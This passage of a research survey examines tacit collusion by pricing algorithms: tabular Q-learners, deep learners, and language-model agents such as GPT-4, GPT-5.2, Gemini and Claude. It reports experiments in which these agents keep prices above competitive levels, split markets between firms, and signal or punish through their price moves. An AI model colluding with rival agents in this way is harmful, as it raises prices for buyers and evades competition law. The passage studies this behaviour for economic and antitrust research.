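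The finished pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.90 on the collusion index across all settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Markets with three sellers scored 0.64 and markets with four scored 0.56. Unequal costs, which kept the human pairs at Chapman from colluding, reduced collusion much less here. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.25, the index was still 0.71.

Only 28 percent of the pairs of sellers ended up charging the same price as each other round after round. Another 37 percent settled on two different constant prices, and the rest went through repeating cycles of prices.

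Two controls suggest that the learners do not overprice in every setting. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that the sellers gave little weight to later rounds, the index fell to 0.16. It was also low when they removed the memory of past prices, so that the sellers could not respond to a price cut. An index of 0.12 could come from the price grid alone, because the grid does not include the exact Nash price.

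To find out what kept prices high, the researchers took the trained pairs, forced one seller to undercut for a single round, and then let both sellers' tables set prices again. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other seller cut its price by about 13 percent in the next round, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. The seller that had undercut also charged a low price in that round, even though its rival's last price had been high. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced a seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the learners had found a reward and punishment strategy by trial and error, in which the punishment was a short price war rather than the grim trigger's permanent one.

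### Punishment, or a failure to undercut

Critics argue that the learners charge high prices because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. The most direct evidence comes from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who studied learners that either had no memory or gave no weight to future rounds. These learners had nothing to gain from high prices and no way to enforce them, yet prices settled well above cost. Asker and colleagues attribute this to the update rule. A standard Q-learner updates only the value of the price it charged, so a single low profit from a low price can stop it from ever choosing that price again. When the learners could also calculate what the other prices would have earned, prices fell.

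Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that the result depends on how those learners explored. Asker and colleagues had filled the tables with starting values that were far too high. Each price a learner tries then earns less than its estimate, so the learner moves on to another, until some estimate matches what the price actually earns. The search can stop before the learner has tried undercutting enough to judge it. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with neutral starting values and random exploration in a market where the unit cost was 1 and buyers would pay up to 2. Learners without memory now ended at about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. Learners with memory also priced competitively when δ was low, but earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when it was high. Calvano and colleagues also point out that learners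 need information about the market to calculate what other prices would have earned, and that some collusion survived even among learners that made this calculation.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how two learners can cooperate without any threat. In the simplest case, learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more in a single round. While both defect, each learner's estimate of what defecting earns falls until cooperating looks better, and both switch. Then an occasional experiment with defection earns a high reward, the estimate rises again, and they switch back. Because the two tend to switch at about the same time, neither gets a reliable estimate of what it would earn by defecting while the other cooperates. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and show that careful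 exploration removes it. The 2023 reply uses that finding as a defense, since the learners in the 2020 experiment explored at random for a very long time.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader version of the exploration argument. They had learners trade electricity stored in batteries and found that seemingly collusive behavior could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophistication. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and a third author add that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. In the original pricing experiment, however, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, and pairs that explored more were also more likely to be playing best responses to each other. Too little exploration therefore explains high prices better in several other experiments than in this one.

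Firms would not necessarily fix the problem by choosing better settings, either. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analyzes a game in which two players each choose how much their Q-learner explores, then collect its long-run profits. In every equilibrium, both earn more than the competitive profit. In simulations, they tend to explore more than would maximize their joint profit, but not enough to eliminate the extra profit.

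Another criticism is that the fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut does not demonstrate punishment. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the market to two possible prices, which let them examine every strategy. They found that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, carried this criticism over to the full table of 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs, reproduced the original pattern, and then switched learning off and tested the finished tables in other ways:

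| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to undercut for one round | Rival's price drops in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | Rival's price drops in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Fill the tables with random numbers, then force a cut | Prices still return to where they were in 70% of trials |
| Match a learner with a partner from another training run | Average collusion index (measured on prices) falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
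| Match a learner with a grim trigger that starts out cooperative | 77% of learners undercut it within four rounds |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the rival's table | The seller would gain 17.5% on average |

The recovery after a cut is weak evidence. In nine out of ten pairs, the two tables lead to the same price or cycle from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues noticed this property in 2020 and interpreted it as a robust way to restart cooperation. They also argued that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot, whereas both sellers in their experiment priced below the level set by a small forced cut. But prices also fall well below their starting level after a forced increase, when the seller has done nothing a rival would want to punish.

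The last test in the table is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half their pairs both sellers were playing best responses to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier calculation considered only a single departure from the usual price, after which the seller goes back to its old table. That kind of price cut lost money in 92 percent of their own pairs, but a seller that planned several rounds ahead could do better. Their training also differed slightly, but in five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, a seller could still gain an average of 10.4 percent by planning ahead. A real firm wouldn't have its rival's full table to plan against, so this figure overstates the temptation it would face. Still, the rival's response deters only sellers that cheat without planning ahead,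 which is much less than the theory of collusion requires.

Epivent and Lambin first reported that these learners respond to a rival's price increase by cutting their own price, a finding the 2023 reply had already addressed. The reply maintains that the behavior is still genuine collusion, because even a grim trigger punishes a move to a higher price, but calls the result puzzling. Whether or not it is collusion, this response makes price leadership impossible. When one seller in a pair at 1.78 moved up to the monopoly price, its rival dropped to about 1.51.

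The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learners can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. At δ = 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6 percent of the same profit today, so a seller would care almost nothing about what happens in round 850,000. Competitors would also have to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which seems to den Boer and colleagues to require an explicit agreement.

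Learners could be trained before they enter the market. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of the training would carry over by giving trained learners new partners and letting them keep learning. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied which pretrained tables and learning rates a self-interested seller would choose for a limited number of rounds against an unfamiliar rival. When the sellers had equal costs, some equilibria among those choices still led to high prices. Collusion weakened when the interaction was shorter, and unequal costs suppressed it substantially, contrary to Calvano and colleagues' 2020 result. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between their pretrained learners.

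### Why a learned punishment would still not be a message

Even if Calvano and colleagues are right that the learners punish price cuts, this behavior would not be communication, because of what the table contains and how slowly it changes.

A signal is a change in behavior, but the learner's state records only price levels. After a round in which A charged 1.93 and B charged 1.47, B looks up the same row whether A has just jumped from 1.47 or has long charged 1.93, and whether A meant to invite B to follow, made a mistake, or picked the price at random. A second round of memory would let the learner distinguish a jump from a steady price, but it would make the table as large as the one for four sellers, and B would still have no estimate of why A moved.

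The single update is also tiny. In the worked example, A's jump raised B's estimated value of keeping its price unchanged by half a percent. B learns nothing about what following A would have earned, because Q-learning updates only the value of the price B charged. To learn that, B has to try a high price while A is also charging one. Two tabular learners therefore cannot establish an understanding through one price jump and can only develop matching habits over many thousands of these coincidences.

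On the sender's side, almost all price increases early in training are random. A tabular learner comes closest to signalling by action after training, when prices are recovering from a price war. Some of its increases then may lower its profit for that round, and it makes them because the table cell's value includes the higher profits that came later. But that value is a single total, which would be the same whether the rival raised its price in response or would have raised it anyway. The third condition for a message depends on that difference.

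Q-learners lose coordination when they meet a new partner, which is consistent with this account. A Q-learner mostly learns responses that fit one particular partner's table, unlike the students in Santa Cruz, who carried what they had learned over to new partners.

### Deep reinforcement learners

A table stores 1.47 and 1.51 as unrelated entries, so experience with one price doesn't change the estimate for the other. Deep reinforcement learners use a neural network instead, so each experience also changes the network's output in similar situations. Two common types are deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the same values as the table, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which directly adjusts how likely the learner is to choose each action.

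Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that better learners colluded less in several two-seller markets, including the one that Calvano and colleagues used. The deep learners DQN and PPO generally ended at lower prices than tabular learners did, closer to the Nash price. When a deep learner competed with a tabular one that had already completed its training, the deep learner soon earned more. High prices were even less likely when a DQN seller faced a PPO seller.

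This fits the suspicion that tabular prices stay high partly because the learners fail to find profitable price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw a similar sensitivity within tabular learning when they made the price grid finer. With 200 prices instead of 15, the average index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. The table then has 8 million cells, too many to visit even once in their 2 million rounds of training. Calvano and colleagues trained their learners until their behaviour settled and still found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices, so the length of training probably matters as well.

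Not every advanced learner competes harder. The 2023 reply cites work by Frick on actor-critic algorithms, which estimate both how good a situation is and what to do in it. These algorithms reportedly learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning does. It is still unclear whether deep learners respond selectively to a rival's actions, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only tabular learners. Either way, a deep learner trained from scratch has to discover from its own profits what tends to follow a price increase, just as a tabular learner does.

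## The case that language model agents signal and answer through their moves

Unlike a tabular learner, a language model has been trained on text about price increases and what tends to follow them. Before the first round, it can describe a price war, explain why two shops might prefer to avoid one, and suggest why a rival has suddenly raised its price. If it can apply this knowledge to the prices it sees, one increase and one reply might be enough to start cooperation.

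This argument doesn't require the models to be unusually clever. An agent with a record of the last 100 rounds can tell a jump from a price that has been high all along, which a table with one round of memory cannot. It can estimate what it would earn by following a rival before trying it. It can also plan in writing to stay at a high price for several rounds while it waits for a rival to respond. Raising the price first can also be profitable, at least with two sellers, because only one rival has to follow. In the two-seller market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a seller that jumps alone from the Nash price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92 loses about half its profit for that round. If the rival follows, the seller makes up the loss in the next round.

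The models understand at least the basics of price competition. In September 2025, Fish and colleagues asked new GPT-4 agents, with no price history or notes, whether charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. All 40 answers were yes, though the question is an easy one.

### Two GPT-4 agents and 300 rounds

To choose a model, Fish and colleagues first tested five as sellers with no competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never found it. The researchers then put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market for 300 rounds at a time. The agents kept written notes as memory, and prices were the only link between them.

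They used two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore different pricing strategies. One, which I'll call the profit prompt, adds that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability".

The other, the sales prompt, allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

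Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the Nash level with both prompts. Pairs with the sales prompt charged 1.69 on average, almost halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Each seller earned 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, which gives a collusion index of 0.55. (Fish and colleagues multiply all quantities by 100, so profits are 100 times larger than in the earlier examples.) Pairs with the profit prompt charged much more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the maximum. At Exeter and Chapman, human pairs who could not talk got no more than halfway to the monopoly price. The markets differ, but GPT-4 agents seem to keep prices high at least as well as students do.

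The results held up when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and when one seller's product was better than the other's. They were much more sensitive to wording. The two prompts differ by a couple of sentences, and information can't explain their different effects, since agents with either prompt already knew that lower prices sell more. Wording also mattered in auctions. In March 2024, pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, where the standard equilibrium is to bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent.

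An instruction to prefer early profits made no such difference. In 12 runs from spring 2025, Fish and colleagues changed the sales prompt to state that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt. Theory doesn't predict much of a change here, so the result doesn't show that the agents ignore the future. With two sellers in this market, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.39, so a seller can prefer early profits and still be patient enough to keep the price high.

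### From hundreds of rounds to GPT-5.2

Earlier simulations were slower. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had two agents running the March 2023 version of GPT-4 sell similar products, with a Nash price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. In a typical run of more than 800 rounds, prices settled at about 7, which earns three-quarters of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, used the same version of GPT-4 and similar price levels. Without communication, prices began to rise only after about 200 rounds and settled near 7 by round 400. When the agents could chat, prices started rising after about 30 rounds and ended near 8. The agents therefore coordinated better with chat than through prices alone, as people do.

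Wu and colleagues argue that the slow rise shows agents learning to cooperate during the game, because agents that remembered the textbook answer would have gone to it at once. That is plausible, but a slow rise is poor evidence that one agent can read another's move immediately. Two sellers that each try slightly higher prices and keep the profitable ones could produce the same pattern. The difference in speed from the later experiments may come largely from memory, because Han and colleagues' agents revised their strategy every 20 rounds, while Fish and colleagues' agents rewrote their notes every round.

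If prices rise because models understand their rivals' moves, we might expect a more capable model to do better. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, at its "high" reasoning setting. They ran 21 pairs with the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both well above the Nash price. Average profit was 27.2 (a collusion index of 0.43), and median profit was 29.2 (an index of 0.60).

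High prices still appear after two years of model progress, but GPT-5.2 agents earned less than GPT-4 agents did with the same prompt. The price level wasn't the main reason, because each seller would have earned about 32.5 if both sellers in every pair had charged 1.79. Some pairs must therefore have charged unequal prices or set prices so high that they lost much of the market. Agents that understand each other well would be expected to avoid both, although one prompt and 21 runs can't show that newer models are worse at this in general.

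### How strongly agents respond to each other

High average prices could come from two agents that ignore each other. Fish and colleagues therefore estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. For GPT-4 pairs with the profit prompt, the result was

$$p_t = \text{constant} + 0.484\,p_{t-1} + 0.103\,r_{t-1}$$

where $p$ is the agent's own price and $r$ is the rival's. Suppose the rival cuts its price by 10 cents for one round. The agent's price falls by about 1 cent in the next round, is still half a cent lower in the round after that, and then gradually recovers. With the sales prompt, the two coefficients are 0.280 and 0.022, so the response is weaker and fades sooner. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward and punishment strategy, and the response is stronger in the pairs that kept prices higher, as the theory of collusion would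 suggest.

However, short-sighted sellers also follow price cuts. In this market, a short-sighted seller that expected a rival's 10-cent cut to last would cut its own price by about 4 cents. According to the equation, a GPT-4 agent facing the same lasting cut would eventually lower its price by only about 2 cents. The agents lower their prices, as they would to punish a rival, but by less than ordinary competition would produce.

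The regression also leaves out the first 100 rounds so that every agent in it has a full price history. This is reasonable for studying how settled prices behave, but it excludes the period in which one seller would most likely have tried to lead the other to higher prices. And because the equation treats price increases and cuts alike, it can't show whether agents are better at following a rival's increases or its cuts.

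Mixed pairs provide some further evidence that agents react to each other. In 21 runs from early 2024, one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the sales prompt. The seller with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than agents with the same prompt had charged when facing each other, so it was not just repeating a fixed price. But competition would also lead a seller to charge less against a cheaper rival, so this result supports the claim that agents respond to a rival's prices but provides little evidence that those prices carry messages.

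### Putting a plan into an agent's notes

The agents' written plans suggest why they might avoid price cuts. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, 239 mention a price war. Fish and colleagues sorted these using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and 221 were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

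To find out whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They returned each of the 42 runs to its state before a chosen round, from round 2 to round 13. They then replaced one agent's plan with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Repeating this for every run, round, agent and sentence gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

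The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, when a unit costs 1 to make. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and the unit cost. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the sales prompt and 0.020 for agents with the profit prompt, probably because the profit prompt agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they didn't write about them.

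A second set of implants used four sentences about undercutting the competitor, and these lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing an agent's insights could have changed its price by itself, but both sets of implants erased them, so the erasure can't explain why one set raised prices and the other lowered them. The content of the notes must have made a difference.

This is good evidence that the notes affect the prices, which researchers usually can't establish for the reasons human managers give. It is weaker evidence that the agents charge more because they expect retaliation. All three sentences about price wars also contain advice against drastic price drops or constant undercutting. An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it had no expectation about its rival's reaction. A better test would insert only a prediction, such as that the rival will match every price cut, and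 let the agent choose its price.

Implantation also changes what an agent has written to itself, but not how its rival behaves. It can therefore help explain why a seller might keep its price high, but it can't show whether the other seller would understand a price increase.

### Dividing two products between two firms

Firms can also avoid competing by each leaving a market to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, using two firms that choose how much to make of each of two products. In the main version, each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and a different product is cheaper for each firm. The price of each product is $100 minus half its total quantity on the market.

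In the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of its more expensive one, for a profit of $1,444. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both earn $1,800. Dropping the more expensive product is a good candidate for a signal by action. It costs a firm about $356 per round while the rival continues as before. If the rival drops its own more expensive product in return and both adjust their output, the firm earns about $356 more than it did at the start.

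Lin and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same model always ran both firms, which could not exchange messages and played 50 rounds without knowing the number in advance. Many of the models divided the products. In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues consider representative, each product ended up with a single seller, and the benefit to buyers fell to 73 percent of its competitive level. A perfectly coordinated pair would have reduced it to 67 percent. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the products in a run where the costs were $49 and $50.

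Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a product they had left, and suggest that the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation. Returning would have been profitable in the short run, since a firm could have added about $200 to its $1,800 by making 20 units of its more expensive product. But the experiment did not force a firm to return, so there is no record of how its rival would have responded. And one Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's notes include a plan to re-enter a market after its rival had cut production there.

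The split also has a simpler explanation. Both firms read in the prompt that making very little of a product, "or even none", may pay off, especially when its costs are high. If each firm followed this hint, it would drop the products that cost it more to make, and the two would divide the market even if each ignored the other.

Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which both products cost $50, which makes the hint less helpful. Two copies of the same model then can't use costs to decide which product each should take, so one has to favor a product and the other has to adjust. In one of these runs, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent planned to watch whether its competitor was "attempting coordination or market division". This is unusually direct evidence of an agent treating a rival's output as a possible message, but it is one excerpt, and it shows only that the agent was looking for a message.

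Agents can settle into specialization very quickly. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, describe a small demonstration with Google Gemini, also with two firms and two products. The firms divided the products completely after two rounds when given a neutral prompt about efficiency, and partially by round five when given a prompt about dominating the competition. This speed rules out slow trial and error, but it isn't necessarily evidence of signalling, since two rounds allow at most one move and one reply, and the firms may have specialized for reasons of their own.

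### Signals sent on instruction

The clearest sequences of signal and answer come from agents whose prompt explained the benefits of cooperating. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, an April 2026 study using Google's Gemini Pro, had two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. An agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of the bids, and it pays its bid whatever share it gets. If $x$ is its own bid and $y$ the other agent's, it earns

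$$\frac{2x}{x+y} - x$$

Equal bids always split the resource in half, so the agents would be better off if both bid less. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9.

The prompt explains this and then gives the agent a strategy for the ten rounds. Under this strategy, the agent bids well below the equilibrium to signal that it wants to cooperate, matches the other agent if it also bids low, and punishes it with a high bid if it doesn't. In round 2 of one run, the first agent bid 0.1 and earned 0.57, and the second bid 0.2 and earned 1.13.

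In round 3, if the first agent expected the other to bid 0.2 again, its most profitable bid would have been about 0.43, which would have earned it 0.94. It stayed at 0.1 instead, reasoning that this would invite the other agent to "meet me" there and that it would still earn more than at the start if the other agent did not. This meets the first condition for a signal by action, because the agent accepted a lower profit that round to change what the other would do. In three runs, the agents ended up close to the best joint outcome.

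Yao and colleagues also tested agents without giving them a strategy. When the prompt gave only the rules and the goal of maximizing total profit over all rounds, the agents recognized that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they had started. When the prompt told them to consider only the current round, they went to the equilibrium. Gemini Pro can evidently carry out a signalling strategy when given one and follow its logic from round to round, but these results give little reason to think it would come up with signalling by itself.

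Wu and colleagues similarly count cooperation as spontaneous only if nothing in the prompt tells the agents to cooperate and the cooperation doesn't come merely from a model's training to be agreeable. Fish and colleagues' agents had no instruction to cooperate, so their high prices meet the first condition. It is much harder to check whether the prices came merely from training to be agreeable.

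Yao and colleagues also ran a game in which two agents choose quantities. Both started at the equilibrium quantity of 5, where each earned 25. In round 2, one agent cut its quantity to 4, which reduced its profit to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent answered by cutting to 4 as well, and by round 5 both had settled at 3.75, where each earned 28.1. Yao and colleagues found this kind of cooperation in agents with a goal spanning several rounds and a prompt that presented the game as one both sides could win.

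The researchers then set one agent's moves directly. When they raised its quantity to 5.625, the other agent raised its own to 5.0, slightly more than the 4.7 that would have been most profitable against that quantity. When they lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5, as if to apologize, the other went back to 3.75. An agent maximizing only its next-round profit would have produced 6.25. This is much better evidence of a reward and punishment strategy than a correlation between prices, because short-term profit can't explain the return to cooperation.

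Cooperation also broke down near the end of the game, which both agents knew was coming. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. If the agents had been choosing moderate quantities only out of habit, they would not have stopped just as the opportunity for future cooperation ran out. The study is small, though, and presents individual runs without measuring how often each pattern occurs. In games with more agents, behavior became erratic when the agents saw only the total of everyone's actions.

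### Following a rival without reading a message

A seller can follow a price increase without seeing it as an invitation. Fish and colleagues sorted their GPT-4 agents' plans by topic and published samples, including the ten sentences most typical of plans to adjust to the competitor. Eight of the ten concern how to respond if the competitor raises its price. In six of these, the agents propose matching the higher price, moving closer to it or pricing somewhat below it. In the other two, they propose a small price cut and a return to a price that had worked before. The agents never describe the increase as an offer in these eight sentences, and in several they treat it as an opportunity to win customers.

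An agent that only wants to undercut its rival slightly can still make price leadership worthwhile. Suppose one seller raises its price to the monopoly level of 1.92 and the other follows to 1.82. The follower earns about 38 and the leader about 29, compared with 22.3 each at the Nash price. The leader would therefore have reason to keep its price high, at least for a while.

The sender's side can be equally ambiguous. The appendix to Fish and colleagues' paper includes the first nine rounds of a run with a slightly different prompt, which also told the agent to pay attention to its competitor:

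| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's price | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Competitor's price | 3.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Agent's profit | 44.0 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 52.9 | 48.6 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 32.7 |

In round 6, the agent raised its price from 1.65 to 2.15. If the competitor had stayed at 2.25, the agent would have earned about 33, much less than the 48.6 it had just made. This looks like a costly signal, but the prompt included a request for risky experiments to gather data, and an experiment would look the same. The competitor lowered its price in that round, and the two sellers then came down together to 1.80, where both earned far more than the Nash profit. By then the agent was planning to charge 25 to 50 cents less than its competitor, although anyone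 who saw only the last two rounds would think the sellers had agreed on a price.

In markets that mix models, one model sometimes becomes a regular price leader. Keppo and colleagues found that when a larger and a smaller model competed, the larger one set the high price and the smaller one followed. In Lee's four-seller markets from September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to pull prices up, and markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Leading cost Gemini money, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's Flash model priced a few cents below it and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini answered a new undercut with its own price cut only about one time in five.

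Lee's result shows that leaders can lose profit relative to their followers, but whether a move is a signal depends on what the leader expected and wanted. Lee used the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and Gemini started from the same high price in every run, so it may have led the others without trying to.

Fish and colleagues could have used their replays to test the remaining condition, that the outcome would have been different without the move, but they changed an agent's own notes instead of its rival's prices. Yao and colleagues did change the rival's moves, and their agent's return to cooperation after the "apology" is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can respond to a move in a way that short-term profit doesn't explain. But their prompt had already pointed the agent toward cooperation. These experiments don't show how often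 one agent's price increase changes what the other does when both have only been told to make money.

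## The case that shared defaults do the work

If shared defaults explain the matching high prices, agents trained on similar text start from the same defaults, adjust their prices for a few rounds and then hold them steady, exchanging very little information. No agent would have to raise its price first or interpret a rival's increase.

People who cannot talk to each other also match each other's choices surprisingly often. The experiments that explain this offer a way to tell whether a match comes from a shared habit or from each person guessing what the other will choose.

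### How people find the same answer

In Schelling's simplest example, two players each call heads or tails and win a prize only if their calls match. The prize is the same either way, so it gives them no reason to prefer heads or tails. Most people still call heads and win, because they rely on the labels. With two unmarked buttons instead of a coin, they would do no better than chance.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden studied such games in 1994 and identified several ways people end up with the same answer. Under "primary salience", the same thing comes to mind, and people would give that answer even if nobody rewarded them for matching. Under "secondary salience", they choose what they expect to come to other people's minds. Under "Schelling salience", they look for a rule that singles out one option, such as naming 1 because it is the smallest positive whole number, even if their own first thought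 was 7. Primary salience is the human counterpart of a shared default. To measure it, an experimenter asks some people to pick any answer and others to match a partner, then compares how often answers agree within each group.

Bardsley and colleagues refined this design in 2010 with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option, some guessed what a partner had picked, and some tried to match the choice of a partner who was trying to match theirs.

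The usual measure is the coordination index (no relation to the collusion index), which is the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If $m_j$ of the $n$ players chose option $j$, it is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten people choose among five options, and the options get 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 votes. The index is the share of pairs who chose the same option, which is (6×5 + 2×1)/(10×9), or 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index of 1.78, where random choice averages 1 and complete agreement scores 5. Because the index counts matches whether or not anyone was trying to match, a single score cannot distinguish a default from a focal point.

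Focal points work best when players don't care which match they reach. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found in 2008 that even tiny payoff differences can cause large coordination failures. If one player earns slightly more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y, each has a reason to hold out for their favorite, and a conspicuous label helps them coordinate much less. Identical sellers earn equal profits at any common price, so they can coordinate on a conspicuous one. Sellers with different costs prefer different prices, which may partly explain why the unequal pairs at Chapman did so badly.

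A legal price ceiling can also be a focal point. Knittel and Stango argued in 2003 that many American credit card issuers tacitly colluded in the early 1980s by charging the highest interest rate their state allowed, even where competition would have produced a lower one.

### How often models agree without trying

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) set out to separate defaults from deliberate matching in language models. In November 2025, they asked 16 models (including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and 301 Americans to name a city, a color, a positive number and nine other things. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another participant of the same kind, and some had to give a different answer. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, in percent.

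| | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

Two copies of a model agreed 58 percent of the time when they had no reason to, and only 14 percentage points more often when they tried to match. People more than doubled their agreement when they tried. Models from different companies also agreed far more often than people did, so different models can share a default.

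Copies of a model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time even when they had a reason to differ. They had other answers available, since agreement fell to 12 percent when Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Copies acting as sellers face a related problem when they try to undercut each other. If both charge the same price and each decides to go five cents below the other, their prices will match again.

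Individual models varied widely around the averages. Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, agreed with itself 92 or 93 percent of the time under all three instructions, as it would if it only followed a default. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when trying to match (79 percent) than when just picking (89 percent). Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with itself 61 percent of the time when just picking, 85 percent when trying to match and 12 percent when trying to differ. As a group, the models that reason in writing before answering agreed less when picking and were better at differing, so defaults may matter less for more capable agents.

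Some of the matching was clearly deliberate. The models answered "1" in 5.8 percent of cases when asked only to name a positive number, and in 78.8 percent when asked to match. A default can't explain that increase, so the experiment supports a mixed account. Models share strong habits, but they can also look for a focal point when the instructions make matching the goal, which pricing prompts don't do.

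### Where models and people part ways

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city. The main comparison uses seven open models from 2024 and 2025: three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss in two sizes. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table gives the average normalized index for people and for two of the model families, each compared only with itself.

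| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People agreed little more often than chance when they picked without trying to coordinate, and their agreement rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they tried. The models agreed much more than people did before trying to coordinate, and improved by 0.15 to 0.29 when they tried. When the researchers pooled the answers of all seven models, so that agents from different families had to match each other, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham.

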